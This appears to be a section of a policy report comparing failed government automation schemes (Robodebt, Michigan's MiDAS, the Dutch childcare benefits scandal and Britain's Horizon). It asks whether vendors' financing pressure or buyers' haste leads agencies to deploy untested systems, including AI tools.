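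Robodebt used no AI. Its main rule, income averaging, spread a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year. If the result was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, the department claimed that the person owed a debt.

A worker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim $500 a fortnight for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings while she claims. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, and she gets a bill for $5,850 that she does not owe.

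The income-averaging rule works only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits have irregular pay. An expert who reported to the royal commission wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not match. The department could have found the flaw by testing the rule on a few hundred old cases for which it already had payslips.

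The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The minister in office when the commission finished put the number of victims at 433,000.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. The government kept using the method until November 2019. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she criticised the rushed launch and the lengths to which public servants went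 "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. Most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS News reported that Holmes had advised against a general compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and had recommended higher welfare payments instead.

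### Why a savings target rewards errors

Robodebt's forecast savings put officials under much the same pressure that an investor's revenue target puts on a company, because any minister who paused the scheme to test it would have had to find the money elsewhere in the budget.

A savings target can distort decisions even more than a revenue target, because wrong debts count as savings just as correct ones do. Suppose a department sends 100,000 notices for $2,000 each, 30% of them wrong, and 85% of recipients pay without arguing, whether or not they owe the money. The department collects $170 million, of which $51 million was never owed. If it checked every case first and dropped the wrong ones, it would collect $119 million. In the budget, checking would appear as a loss of $51 million plus the cost of the staff who did it.

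The vendors in the earlier examples did not profit from each mistake, but the companies in Medicare's trial can, because Medicare pays them for refusals.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan also wanted to recover lost money. State auditors found that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million while the unemployment agency was overwhelmed with claims during the Great Recession, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In October 2013 the agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether people already paid had committed fraud.

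MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. In some cases it also spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum.

Estimates of how often MiDAS was wrong depend on which cases people looked at:

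| Cases | Accusations that failed |
|---|---|
| Those that claimants appealed | 92% |
| More than 62,000 that nobody appealed, reviewed by the state | About 70% |
| Cases from 2013 to 2015 that staff had rechecked by May 2017 | 47.5% |

The first figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). It probably overstates the error rate for all cases, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. The second, from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), covers the most people. The state reversed about 44,000 of the cases it covers and refunded $20.8 million. The last comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and covers only part of the agency's review. Even that figure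 implies that about half of the fraud determinations were wrong.

An agency learns little from complaints if the people it accuses do not appeal, and 62,000 never did. Auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified those it accused, so many could not appeal in time. The agency did not promise to have staff double-check the computer's findings until the autumn of 2015, two years after the launch, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2017) that people had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

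Fast Enterprises provided the core system, and SAS, which was owned by its founders, provided part of the fraud detection. Neither company was publicly traded. But the state stood to gain from penalties. The blog Boing Boing (2016) reported that they went into a fund that lawmakers then used to balance the state budget. A blog is a weak source for such a serious charge, and how the money was later used doesn't show that officials launched the system to raise it. The 2011 audit is better evidence that officials wanted to recover losses.

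The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error. From 2013 its own risk-scoring model helped choose which claims to investigate, and counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Ministers had promised a crackdown after a widely reported fraud by a Bulgarian gang, and they expected the extra investigations to pay for themselves. A parliamentary committee called the outcome an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

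All three governments used fairly simple software and strongly wanted to recover money. These cases show that agencies can deploy an untested system without investor pressure on the vendor. Such pressure could still matter, because a government that already wants savings may be the easiest customer for a vendor that needs sales.

### Horizon, whose vendor did need the money

Britain's Horizon system is harder to classify. It ran the accounts of the country's post offices, and its faults made it show cash shortages that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches. By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, redress schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

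The project began in May 1996, when the Benefits Agency and the Post Office's branch business hired Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, which belonged to Fujitsu of Japan. Pathway was to pay benefits through a swipe card and automate every branch for about £1 billion. Under the Private Finance Initiative, a government policy of having companies fund public projects, Pathway bore the cost of development and earned nothing until the system worked.

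Government budget rules helped the weakest bid win the Benefits Payment Card contract. According to the National Audit Office's *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* (2000), the purchasers ranked Pathway last of three bidders on eight of eleven technical and management criteria. But the project could stay out of the government's capital spending only if the vendor took on the risk of fraud, with damages of up to £200 million. The other two bidders added the full £200 million to their prices, while Pathway added £20 million, as if it had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay. The purchasers felt they had to accept Pathway's bid or drop the project.

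The project was soon years late, and ICL had spent hundreds of millions of pounds without being paid. In December 1998 it offered to take a loss of £126 million and proposed that the purchasers accept the system after technical and simulated tests, with no full live trial before the national launch. The Department of Social Security refused because it feared for people who depended on benefits, and ICL revised the proposal.

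This is the clearest case in these histories of a vendor under financing pressure asking for weaker tests. The department refused even though each month of delay cost it about £15 million, so a savings motive does not always make a buyer careless. It had recently had trouble with a new national insurance computer system and would have had to deal with any unpaid claimants itself.

### The decision to continue in 1999

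The public inquiry into Horizon has published evidence on ICL's finances and on the government's decision, but not its findings on either. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their redress. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026), the inquiry's chair wrote that the remaining five volumes were still some months from being ready. He has already found that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that a later version of Horizon could show false losses.

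ICL almost certainly faced financial deadlines. Fujitsu planned to float ICL on the stock market in 2000. According to a telegram in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Project Horizon* (1999), ICL's chief executive, Keith Todd, told the British ambassador in Tokyo in January 1999 that a failed project would undermine the flotation and eliminate 700 to 900 jobs. Three months later Fujitsu set aside £300 million in its accounts for losses on the project. It could reverse this provision only if the government agreed binding terms by early May, when ICL had to file its own accounts.

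The government adjusted its timetable to suit ICL. Alan Milburn, the Treasury's second most senior minister, told the prime minister that officials were promising the company a decision by 10 May and up to £8 million towards its costs in the meantime. The briefing attached to his note, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *BA/POCL* (1999), listed 146 unresolved problems in the trials then under way.

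ICL did not get the deal it wanted, however. On 12 May, the day its accounts were due, ministers told Todd that they could not afford the preferred option, and the accounts went in with a loss provision. Twelve days later the government announced that it would drop the benefit card and keep the automation of post offices. The consultants KPMG had compared the options with the existing paper system, in millions of pounds:

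| Option | Social Security | Post Office | Public sector overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the whole project | +1,477 | −361 | +1,117 |
| Cancel everything | +1,990 | −1,447 | +543 |
| Drop the card, keep the automation | +1,958 | −1,406 | +552 |

Ministers doubted that ICL could deliver the first option, and a further six-month delay would have cut its value by up to £110 million. The option they chose came out only £9 million ahead of outright cancellation, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so other considerations must have decided the choice.

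ICL's survival was one consideration in deciding whether to cancel the Horizon contract. Trade officials warned that cancellation would put ICL's flotation at serious risk and that Fujitsu, which had invested more than £700 million in Britain, would see it as a breach of faith. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *BA/POCL Automation* (1999) records both their views and the Treasury's contrary advice to end the contract. Stephen Byers, the trade secretary, told ICL's chief executive, Keith Todd, that the alternative to a deal was "termination, armies of lawyers and a PR disaster", according to Woolard's minutes, *Horizon* (1999).

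Ministers also had reasons to make a deal that were unrelated to ICL's finances. They feared post office closures, and the Post Office said that starting again would delay automation by two or three years. In December 1998, Geoff Mulgan, an adviser to Tony Blair, recognised that short-term considerations pointed strongly towards a deal. He still narrowly favoured risking cancellation, and his *Horizon, ICL and the Post Office* (Mulgan, 1998) warned of a "possibly unreliable" system. He later urged the government to be bolder about abandoning failing projects.

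The Post Office launched Horizon nationally despite complaints from the trial branches. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* reported that some subpostmasters at a June 1999 meeting feared "a tragedy was not far away". A former Post Office executive told the inquiry that the organisation had invested too much to stop, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office changed view of Horizon problems before roll out*. Anthony Oppenheim, Pathway's former finance director, testified that the Post Office should have halted the launch until the faults were fixed. His evidence is self-interested, since it shifts blame from his employer to its customer.

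Horizon therefore partly supports the financing claim. ICL's need for money led it to ask for weaker tests, and its accounting dates set the pace of the decision. But the buyer's budget rule had selected the bidder that would take on the risk for the lowest price, and the Post Office, which had no private investors, went ahead despite known faults and then prosecuted its own subpostmasters. ICL's influence worked mostly through ministers, who were less willing to cancel because they did not want the company to collapse. Governments could become similarly reluctant to let an AI developer fail if that would mean losing jobs and data centres.

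ICL, the Fujitsu subsidiary that developed the Post Office's Horizon system, never listed on the stock market. In 2026, more than 25 years after Horizon's launch, Fujitsu's share of responsibility for the harm was unsettled and a parliamentary committee was still urging the company to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

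### The danger of waiting too long

Some people who worry about advanced AI think the greater danger is that governments will adopt it too slowly. They point out that agencies lack technical staff, have slow purchasing procedures and run old computer systems, and that officials get little credit for trying something new. In their view, companies face fewer such obstacles and pull ahead, and governments then lose the ability to supervise them or to respond to emergencies that AI causes.

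Advocates of early, gradual adoption argue that pressure to automate keeps building while an agency waits. After a scandal or a crisis, they say, the agency buys in a hurry, with few staff who know how to test a system and little bargaining power over the vendor. They recommend faster purchasing of vetted products, clear rules that separate low-risk from high-risk uses, more in-house experts and controlled places to try out new tools.

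Some historical evidence supports them. Michigan automated its unemployment office after a recession had overwhelmed it, and Congress set its deadline for new voting machines after punch-card ballots failed in the 2000 election. Britain's post offices still ran on paper in the 1990s, which is one reason the Post Office was unwilling to start again without ICL.

The premise that agencies are falling behind has weakened since 2024, because federal money committed to AI contracts has grown more than tenfold. Most of that growth is in defence, though, so a benefits office may still be falling behind. A more serious objection is that agencies do not learn to test AI by using it. Veterans' hospitals have used chat tools for clinical notes without being able to tell which notes AI helped to write. Preparing tools outside government would not help much in an emergency either, since agencies would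 still have to approve them and train staff to use them.

An agency can avoid both dangers by testing tools early without deploying them early. In the first section's example, a harmful system did $46 million of damage in six months. If a crisis forces the agency to choose an untested system in a hurry, and there is a 30% chance that the system is harmful, the expected loss is $13.8 million. A standing team that had already tested the likely tools would avoid that loss. If the team cost $1 million a year, it would be worth having whenever the yearly chance of such a crisis was above about 7%. This estimate assumes that the agency ends up buying the tools the team tested, which is optimistic when models change every few months.

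### How to tell the two explanations apart

The amount of testing should vary with the vendor's finances if financing pressure causes premature deployment, and with the buyer's deadlines and savings targets if governments rush for their own reasons.

| Comparison | Expected if vendors' finances matter | Expected if buyers' haste matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich and cash-poor vendors under the same agency rules | Cash-poor vendors' systems go live with less testing | Little difference |
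| One vendor before and after it raises money | It resists testing less afterwards | No change |
| Systems that agencies buy and systems they build | Bought systems get less testing | Little difference |
| Agencies with and without a savings target | Little difference | Agencies with a target test less |

Both causes may contribute, in which case the size of each gap would matter more than whether it exists. Researchers would also have to account for the type of system, since agencies tend to build simple tools themselves and buy complex ones. A vendor short of cash may also be worse at its job, and its failures would then look like effects of financing pressure. Comparing the same vendor before and after a funding round avoids that problem, just as the better studies of workplace injuries compared each firm with itself.

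The veterans' department exempted both its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat from the safeguards for high-impact systems. This small comparison fits the explanation based on buyers' haste, although Microsoft is too rich for the case to show how a struggling vendor would behave. Medicare's trial put six companies under the same rules with the same start date. If Medicare published an independently checked error rate for each company, researchers could compare those rates with the companies' cash reserves, but six companies could support only a tentative answer.

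A convincing study needs many more cases. If agencies skipped proper tests in 40% of deployments by financially secure vendors and 60% by financially weak ones, researchers would need about 95 deployments from each group to detect the gap reliably. If the figures were 45% and 55%, they would need nearly 400 from each. The veterans' department has 90 high-impact uses in operation, so a study would have to combine several agencies or states. The inventories would also have to include test results.

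Agencies could also record who asked for each change to an acceptance test, and publish the record when the system goes live. In August 2000, British auditors reported that ICL had asked to skip Horizon's live trial. By then, the Post Office had installed the system in about 8,000 branches.
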